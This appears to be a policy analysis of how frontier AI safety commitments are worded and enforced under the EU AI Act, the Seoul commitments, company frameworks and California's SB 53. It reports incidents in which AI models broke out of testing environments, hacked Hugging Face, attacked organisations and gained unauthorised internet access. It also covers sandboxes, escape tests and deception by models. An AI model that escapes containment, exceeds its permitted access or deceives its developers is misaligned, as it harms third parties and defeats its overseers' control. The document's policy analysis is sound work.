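Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. It can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in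 California. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model or order its recall. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies that had not been in contact were therefore more likely to get a formal request, which fits what non-signatories could expect from the guidelines.

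Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". On this reading, officials judge all providers against the code. That goes somewhat further than the Act, which requires companies that haven't signed to comply with Articles 53 and 55, but not with the code's chapters.

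The code's hardest test so far involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information, with replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

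In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been fined.

Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 55 does not apply to a model still in testing. But Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's *development*, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The exclusion would also not apply to a model that was already on sale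 when it broke out of a test.

The code is clearer than the Act, because its signatories commit to assessing and mitigating risk along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic may have promised more than the Act requires. But to fine them, the Commission would still have to show that the Act itself applied, because its power to fine comes from the Act.

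So far, signing the code has not worked as a safe harbour. It has made a company's dealings with the AI Office more predictable and may reduce a fine, but two prominent signatories still faced questions after a serious failure. A full safe harbour might have ended the matter sooner. Appendix 4 lists sandboxes, isolated environments for running a model, as the measure against a model copying its own weights out of the company. If a developer installed a sandbox and the model escaped with its weights anyway, a provision like Britain's section 49 would let the developer answer that it had taken the listed measure. Under the European code, it would also have to show that its protection was adequate for a model that turned out to be capable of escaping.

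## How voluntary frontier-safety commitments are worded

Frontier developers began publishing safety policies almost two years before the European code was ready. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and the UK government encouraged other leading companies to publish theirs before the AI Safety Summit that November. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which came out five days before the summit, describes nine processes that readers could look for in these policies.

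The government called the list a "potential menu" and wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Six of the nine processes match promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights. The other three are controls on training data, measures against misuse, and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how it will strengthen its precautions as its models become more capable. The government warned that some items might be technically infeasible or undesirable. A company could leave out any of the nine without breaking a promise, and adopting them all gave it no legal protection.

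The menu is not binding, but it describes some very firm commitments. Under responsible capability scaling, a company sets risk thresholds, commits to specific mitigations at each one and prepares to pause if those mitigations are not in place. The government recommended tying thresholds to "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested buffers. For example, if a model would be dangerous at a score of 60 per cent on some test, the company might act at 45 per cent.

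The government accepted that nobody could yet write tests that would reliably detect every risk. It therefore suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. Observers will agree less often about these than about test scores, because people can differ over whether an unexpected result is alarming.

### What an outsider can check under the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have since joined, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. The commitments are voluntary, but they are worded as promises rather than as options to choose from.

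Under Clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. An outsider can check whether a company has published all this. But the companies choose their own thresholds, so a lax threshold does not obviously break the clause.

In Clause III, on safeguards, companies promise to explain how they will identify and implement mitigations, including safety and security measures "such as" modifying a system's behaviour and protecting unreleased model weights with robust security controls. Here too, an outsider can check little more than whether the explanation exists. The two named measures are examples, so leaving one out is not clearly a breach. The Seoul text does not define "including". If the word had the meaning it has in the European code, a company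 would need some safety measures and some security measures, but could still choose which.

Clause IV is much firmer. A company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. An outsider who knew the threshold, the test results and the safeguards could sometimes identify a breach without any argument about reasonable care. In practice, the company controls all three and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. Clause VII also lets it withhold some sensitive information from the public.

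Suppose a company's threshold is a model that enables three in ten biology students to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. If four in ten succeed in its trial, and it publishes the result and releases the model with no new safeguards, anyone can see that it has breached its commitment. If its threshold had been a model that gives "meaningful uplift", it could have published the same result and concluded that the uplift was not meaningful.

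Most company frameworks contain some version of Clause IV. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks available in December 2025, and for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the strength of these conditions and gave no company more than 50 per cent. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta committed more clearly to stop development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a test that a model no more dangerous than a rival's might never meet.

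The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had not kept it, including Mistral and Zhipu.

### Safeguards for a model that could help make a biological weapon

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for models that could help people without much expertise or money make biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, gave the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, refers to people with low to medium resources. The companies differ more in how they describe the safeguards such a model needs.

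OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, the same duty applies during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI illustrates this standard with examples. To stop malicious users, it might make the model resist jailbreaks, monitor its use and restrict some access to vetted users. OpenAI also lists ways to test whether such safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide and can accept the remaining risk.

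The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, objects that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains "only illustrative examples of safeguards". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI mostly doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

Both criticisms are fair to the text. But the institute compares companies with the European code, whose list of safety mitigations is also illustrative. The important difference is that a regulator can challenge what the code's signatories choose. The institute notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 with several layers of protection, including refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against offending accounts. OpenAI therefore did more than list possibilities, but outsiders could not have known from the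 framework which protections it would choose.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set an "ASL-3 Deployment Standard" for models at that level. Anthropic had to model the threats, use several layers of defence, attack its own safeguards to test them, fix weaknesses quickly and monitor use. The aim was to make it "highly unlikely" that attackers with realistic resources could consistently extract dangerous help. The measures were compulsory, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic described them as high-level outcomes, without measurable procedures.

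Google DeepMind's framework mainly requires a process. The company develops mitigations and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the case before release. The framework lists mitigations the company "may include" but does not promise any of them. For security, it refers to RAND's levels of protection for model weights but does not specify the measures for each level, because the company expects these to "evolve substantially".

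Suppose a jailbreak spreads online and for a week lets novices get dangerous instructions from all three companies' models. OpenAI could answer that its leaders had judged the risk sufficiently minimised, and a missing safeguard would not by itself prove them wrong. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have been in clear breach if it had no monitoring, but could have argued that it complied if its monitoring was merely poor. Google DeepMind could produce its safety case, and a critic would have to show that the reasoning was bad.

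Companies write more precisely about protecting model weights than about preventing misuse. Amazon's security section fills nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. In the SaferAI study, the best score for security measures was 74 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols from ordinary cybersecurity. The European code is also more specific about security.

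### Why companies want flexibility

In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Meta chooses its full set of mitigations after assessing the model's risks and deciding how to release it. Both companies have good reason not to fix every safeguard in advance, since a filter that works against this year's jailbreaks may fail against next year's. But this doesn't justify vagueness about who decides, because a company can name the committee that will review a safety case without predicting how AI will develop.

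Companies also want to be able to respond to competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar provision in version 2.2, reasoning that its own addition to the risk "would be small" if a rival had already released such a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

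This reasoning is persuasive for a single company but dangerous when the whole industry follows it. Suppose three developers all check users' identities before giving them access to a model with advanced biology skills. One drops the check to win customers. The second decides that its own model now adds little to the danger and drops the check too. The third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Stelling and colleagues report the concern that companies could collectively weaken their safeguards in this way, and suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least let outsiders see the process begin.

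### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues first published their grades in December 2025. They assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, where 0 means the framework does not mention the subject and 50 means a structured approach with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

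Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

| Group of criteria | Lowest and highest score | Median | Score from adopting every leading practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
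| Risk governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column combines the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind these scores would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This suggests that many companies could promise more without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy board committees and internal audits from banks. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where companies would need measures of acceptable risk that may not exist yet.

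The 54 per cent may still overstate how well the industry is doing. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in model capabilities. Such a company might have good ideas that the leaders have missed, but it might also find it easy to make strict promises because its models are unlikely to reach the level at which those promises apply. Another complication is that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 per cent.

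The study gives no figure for agreement between graders. One researcher first scored three groups of criteria, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. Without a measure of agreement like the one in the Australian nursing-home study, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of a real difference. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

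Comparing the grades with those of other organisations does not settle the matter either. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent. But Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and other graders also considered evidence such as published safety research, so the different grades for Meta do not necessarily contradict each other.

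A framework that relies on illustrative measures will score badly under this method, because the graders reward firm and specific promises. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies have promised than of how safe their models are. A company could score well for a clear threshold set far too high. Companies also break promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, after committing to share such results.

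### How the wording has changed

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both loosened some of their promises.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | xAI would notify it "immediately" (February 2025) | "we may notify" (August 2025) |
| xAI: outside experts | External teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" show vetted teams unredacted versions of its publications |
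| Google DeepMind: revising a safety case | The case "will be updated" (version 2.0) | The case "may be updated if deemed necessary" (version 3.0) |
| Google DeepMind: models that speed up AI research | A substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

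Each change makes a promise harder for outsiders to check. If Google DeepMind had failed to revise a safety case after a new kind of attack, a critic could have cited version 2.0, but under version 3.0 the company can reply that it did not consider a revision necessary. The companies may have kept the same practices, but they did not clearly justify the new wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed it because they had learned something or merely because they wanted more freedom.

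Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026 and explained its reasons at length. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if the company could not make a model safe enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists this among his reasons for doubting the company. The change is hard to reconcile with Clause IV of the Seoul commitments, although they allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

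Version 3 relies on regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success and explained how it would compare the method with the bug bounty. It reported finishing in October 2026.

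This goal is more specific than "sufficiently minimized", and it is easy to check whether Anthropic announced a result on time. But the company ran the comparison itself, and the goal was tied to a date, not to a model's abilities. If Anthropic had missed the deadline, the goal's wording would not have stopped it from releasing a more dangerous model in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes risks in terms of likelihood. For example, it says it is "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe and pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) that nobody has noticed. Outsiders can't verify such a claim with a checklist, but they can examine the argument for it. Zvi notes that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The August report also lists changes to the policy since the previous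 report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds can still change, but the list lets readers see the changes without comparing two editions line by line.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied its new safety measures were solely a response to one of its models breaching Hugging Face in July. The other factor was an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

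OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI described its security measures for High models in detail but barely described those for Critical models. OpenAI had postponed those details until they were needed, and by then it was already dealing with a breach.

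OpenAI has since published much more specific information. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI reported in November that it trained models without live internet access and tested the barriers by having teams of models try to escape. It also claimed it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Models must pass a safety review before employees can use them outside the research environment, and another before public release.

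An auditor could time the 35 seconds but could not measure "sufficiently minimized". However, these figures only describe what OpenAI was doing in November. If it later allowed two minutes, it would break a commitment only if it had also put the 35-second figure in its framework. A company that wants to stay flexible has good reason to publish such numbers in a report and leave them out of its framework.

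The penalties in California's SB 53 may strengthen that incentive, and Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Calvin calls weaker than its main policy. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a framework for the Californian and European requirements. It still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Companies probably favour separate documents partly because they can make ambitious voluntary promises in one without risking penalties for all of them.

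OpenAI's main voluntary framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though narrower in other respects, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Regulation led OpenAI to write these down, as they are two of the four risks that every signatory of the European code must assess.

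Companies sometimes show more restraint than they have promised. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In December, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilateral pauses. The delay is reassuring about the company's intentions at the time, but others cannot plan around it, because Anthropic could decide differently about the following model.

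### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

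The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the most room for improvement. Of the six signatories, only OpenAI had scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk, with 90 per cent. Anthropic had scored 25 per cent, and the other four 10 per cent or less. The graders read only the companies' safety frameworks, so some of those four may have suitable committees that the frameworks do not mention. Outsiders can still easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor and set up a committee.

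It is harder to check whether the controls work. The phrase "robust internal control", quoted in NDTV Profit's report of the signing, is another vague standard. An auditor needs something definite to compare a company's conduct with, and will often have to use the company's own framework. Anthropic's version 2.2 already provided for outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right executives had approved a safeguards report, but not whether the safeguards would work.

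## One commitment drafted four ways

An auditor can check a promise only against its wording. Suppose a frontier AI developer wants to promise the public that it will protect its model weights from theft. It can leave the security measures unspecified or list them. If it lists them, it has to decide whether they are required, are only examples, or are enough to keep the promise.

RAND (2024) named seven measures that developers should adopt first. None was in wide use at the time, but RAND thought that companies could introduce all of them within a year. The drafts below use four measures adapted from that list:

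- keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems
- give access only to named employees who need it for their work
- run a programme to detect employees who may steal or leak the weights
- hire an outside team every year to try to steal the weights

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare standard | "We will take reasonable care to prevent the theft of our model weights." |
| Non-binding examples | The same sentence, then: "The four measures below are examples of what may help. Taking them does not prove that we have kept this promise, and omitting them does not prove that we have broken it." |
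| Safe harbour | The same sentence, then: "If we take all four measures below, we have kept this promise." |
| Comply or explain | The same sentence, then: "We will also take the four measures below. Before we depart from one, we will publish our reason and what we do instead." |

### Two developers

Alder, a hypothetical developer, takes all four measures on the list, none of which deals with suppliers. Attackers break into a company that supplies Alder's server software and hide code in a routine update. The code silences the alerts on the monitored systems and sends out the weights, disguised as diagnostic data, over two weeks.

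Birch, another invented company, takes none of the four measures. Its weights sit on thousands of machines in several countries, and hundreds of employees can copy the files. But Birch encrypts the files, and only sealed chips can decrypt them, and the chips do not release the readable weights. RAND recommends this technique, called confidential computing, but it is not one of the four. Assume that nobody has stolen Birch's weights and that they are exactly as hard to steal as they would be with all four measures.

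In the next table, "undecidable" means that people who knew all the facts could still reasonably disagree about whether the developer kept its promise, and that nobody has the authority to settle the matter.

| Draft | Alder | Birch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare standard | Undecidable | Undecidable | Each developer judges its own care. |
| Non-binding examples | Undecidable, though the four measures support Alder's case | Undecidable, though Birch will have to explain its choice to critics | Each developer judges its own care. |
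| Safe harbour | Kept | Undecidable, because only the general promise applies | Anyone with access to Alder's records can check the measures. Birch judges its own care. |
| Comply or explain | Kept on the four measures, undecidable on the general promise | Broken if Birch published no explanation. Otherwise kept on the four measures and undecidable on the general promise | Any reader can check whether an explanation exists. Each developer judges its own care. |

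The bare standard and the version with non-binding examples produce the same verdicts, and the examples only make the argument more specific. After the theft, a journalist with only the bare standard could ask Alder whether it had been careful, while one with the examples could ask whether the outside team had ever tried to get in through a supplier.

Only the safe harbour version gives a clear answer about whether Alder kept its commitment. Under that version Alder complied, which is odd given that it lost the weights, and it would have complied even if its own engineers had warned about the supplier six months earlier. RAND wrote that developers should treat its security levels as guidelines and not as part of a compliance regime, and Alder's case illustrates why.

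Only the comply-or-explain draft would let an outsider prove a breach by Birch from public documents alone. The breach would be Birch's silence, and its security might still be excellent. Meanwhile, a developer with no defences at all could keep this part of the pledge by publishing a note saying that the four measures were too expensive and that it trusted its staff instead. Critics would then have to rely on the general promise. The European code closes this gap by requiring the substitute to achieve the same objective, but somebody has to judge whether it does, and a purely voluntary pledge has no AI Office to do so.

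### Why leave the details open?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail against fixing safety measures too early. It is mainly about regulation, and what it calls a principle is called a standard here. It recommends that lawmakers start with broad duties, such as keeping frontier AI "safe and secure", have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers meet them, and write more rules as good practice emerges. It also warns against too much detail in voluntary standards. A standard with non-binding examples fits this argument because it gives some guidance without fixing the safety measures.

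Their case depends largely on how new the field is. They think testing a model for dangerous capabilities still relies more on judgment than on established methods, so a detailed rule about it could soon be obsolete. American biosafety guidance for laboratories, by contrast, can go into details such as where to put handwashing sinks because its writers knew what worked.

Developers also know things regulators don't, including which techniques work on their own models. A rule that required the four measures would force Birch to replace an equally good defence, and other developers would have no reason to invent a better one. Rules also encourage box-ticking, where a company takes the listed measures and stops asking whether they work, as Alder might have done under the safe harbour.

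The argument is weaker for model weights than for most other subjects. Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices and want abstract requirements for several, including capability testing and controls on training data. They place security controls "in the middle of the spectrum". These controls are complicated and depend on how each company builds its systems, and it is unclear how well some AI-specific defences work. But national security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets, and experts have already written fairly prescriptive guidance. A pledge about weights can therefore be more definite than one about preventing misuse, for example.

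### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their recommendations, and accept that a heavier use of rules may be better if any of them is wrong:

- The risks from frontier AI change quickly, and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
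- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Events have supported the first assumption, that the risks change quickly. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Someone listing security measures in 2024 would probably have had human thieves in mind.

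Companies have also found ways to copy a model's abilities without touching its weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Developers can try to block suspicious accounts, but foreign buyers have bought logs of other people's conversations with the models. A company could take all four measures, lose no weights and still see a rival reproduce much of what made the weights valuable. The company would have kept its promise under every draft, because distillation isn't theft of the weights.

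The assumption that safety practices are new fits weight security less well. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, so they warrant some caution. But Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security could not stop the most sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers.

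Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted by the Financial Times, said companies could isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can see. These measures require no scientific breakthrough, but they could slow down research. The problem still looks technical only at RAND's fifth and highest security level, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has claimed nobody can yet reach.

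There is now much more evidence that developers' incentives differ from the public's. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that its old thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure, but he had an interest in saying so.

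It is less clear what this means for drafting. Schuett and colleagues admit that bad incentives could favour either approach, because a company may abuse its discretion under a standard or game a rule. xAI's record supports both worries. It promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, so even a precise threshold left room for argument about its scope. A later model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit, though one score does not prove that xAI gamed the rule.

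The two assumptions about regulators are in tension, because regulators who lack the expertise to write rules may also struggle to judge whether Birch's sealed chips are as good as the four measures. Schuett and colleagues think that judging is much easier than specifying, which is plausible, but judging weight security still takes specialists who can inspect the systems. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post. One resignation is weak evidence about an agency's abilities, though it hardly helps.

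The largest developers can certainly tolerate uncertainty about their duties. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert quoted in the article suggested that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. But a company that can tolerate a vague duty will not necessarily interpret it in the public's favour.

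### When the promise is vague and the company is the judge

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad duties, provided that regulators have investigative powers and the discretion to correct bad practices. They suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Voluntary pledges lack this oversight, so the developer writes the standard, picks the measures and then decides whether they were good enough.

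OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group for which Gallagher also writes, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

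OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that, lacking a definitive way to measure such independence, it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

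The Midas Project could not get a verdict even though it had a published promise, a published safety report and a law that makes such promises enforceable. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. If OpenAI had only listed the safeguards as examples, the group's case would have been weaker.

Examples can also mislead readers who take them for promises. If a company lists four security measures "for example", most readers will give it credit for all four, whatever its disclaimer says. Many people similarly believed that Anthropic's old pause commitment was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so the commitment was always conditional.

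Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own commitments more clearly from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moves RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to withstand state attackers, from the commitments to the recommendations. Williams and Freund rightly say that this weakens the company's future security commitments, but they also think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise nobody expects to follow.

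Proof is also a problem, because outsiders may never learn of a theft. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must report unauthorised access to its weights only if this results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole Alder's weights and caused no visible harm for a year, Alder would have no duty under this provision to tell the state during that time. An employee would be the most likely person to expose the theft. The act forbids developers to punish staff who work on serious safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about a suspected violation, which includes a failure to follow the published framework. But if the framework promised only reasonable care, an employee who saw that Alder had ignored its suppliers would struggle to call this a violation.

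### A safe harbour with no law behind it

If a pledge creates no legal duty, a safe harbour has no liability to protect the company from. The company can only use it to state in advance what it will count as success. This is somewhat useful, because Alder's security staff know what to budget for and an auditor has four things to check, but critics can still reject the company's definition.

The pledge would matter more if somebody used the stolen weights to cause serious harm and the victims sued Alder for negligence. Their lawyers could offer the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer does. SB 53 would not prevent this, because the act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law.

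A court might use the four drafts differently. The bare standard adds almost nothing to ordinary negligence law. A list of examples is more useful to the victims because it shows that the developer knew about each measure and thought it worth mentioning. If Birch had lost its weights, it would have to explain why it took none of the measures in its own pledge. The disclaimer would help Birch, but a jury might not find it very persuasive.

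Alder could show that it had met its own safe harbour, and the court could take this as evidence of care, particularly if outside experts had recommended the same measures. But Alder's definition would not bind the court. Hand reasoned in *The T.J. Hooper* that even a practice common to a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care, and one company's definition should count for no more. The court could still find that checking software from suppliers was cheap and obviously necessary.

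The comply-or-explain version might serve Birch best. An explanation published before any theft would show that Birch had considered the four measures and had a reason for choosing something else. Optrex ignored its lawyers' advice, and its defence failed because that advice was on record. Birch's record would help its defence, provided the explanation was good.

Legislators could also turn a voluntary list into a safe harbour later, as Ohio did when it attached a legal defence to existing security frameworks. A developer drafting a list today therefore has some reason to consider how it would work in a statute.

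### What happens once a promise is enforceable

SB 53 changes these incentives by penalising large developers that do not comply with their own frameworks. Suppose Alder and Birch copy the drafts into the frameworks they must publish.

Under the bare standard or the version with examples, the Attorney General would have to prove that a developer had not taken reasonable care. Leaving out an example would not be a violation by itself. Under comply or explain, Birch would be liable if it forgot to publish its explanation, however safe its weights were. The act's good-faith exemption would not protect it, because the exemption covers false or misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

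The safe harbour becomes stronger than it was as a voluntary promise, because California would enforce whatever the developer wrote, including a safe harbour the developer wrote for itself. A court would decide whether Alder had complied with its own framework, and under that framework the four measures are enough. The wording of the act seems to support this result, though a judge might dislike it. Victims who sued for negligence would not face the same obstacle.

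A cautious lawyer would therefore choose examples or a safe harbour that is very easy to meet. If a framework promises 20 security measures, the Attorney General can look for 20 possible violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million if a court counts them separately. If the same framework lists the 20 measures as examples, omitting all of them might still be careless, but no single omission is a violation. Most readers would see almost no difference between the two versions.

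The penalties are small for companies of this size, as Gallagher observes, so they alone are unlikely to decide how the companies word their commitments. A public finding that a company had broken its safety promises would probably hurt more. The law firm ZwillGen advises large developers to comply rigorously with their frameworks because misleading statements may now bring civil liability. A developer could follow that advice by strengthening its safety programme to match its framework, but cutting commitments from the framework would be cheaper.

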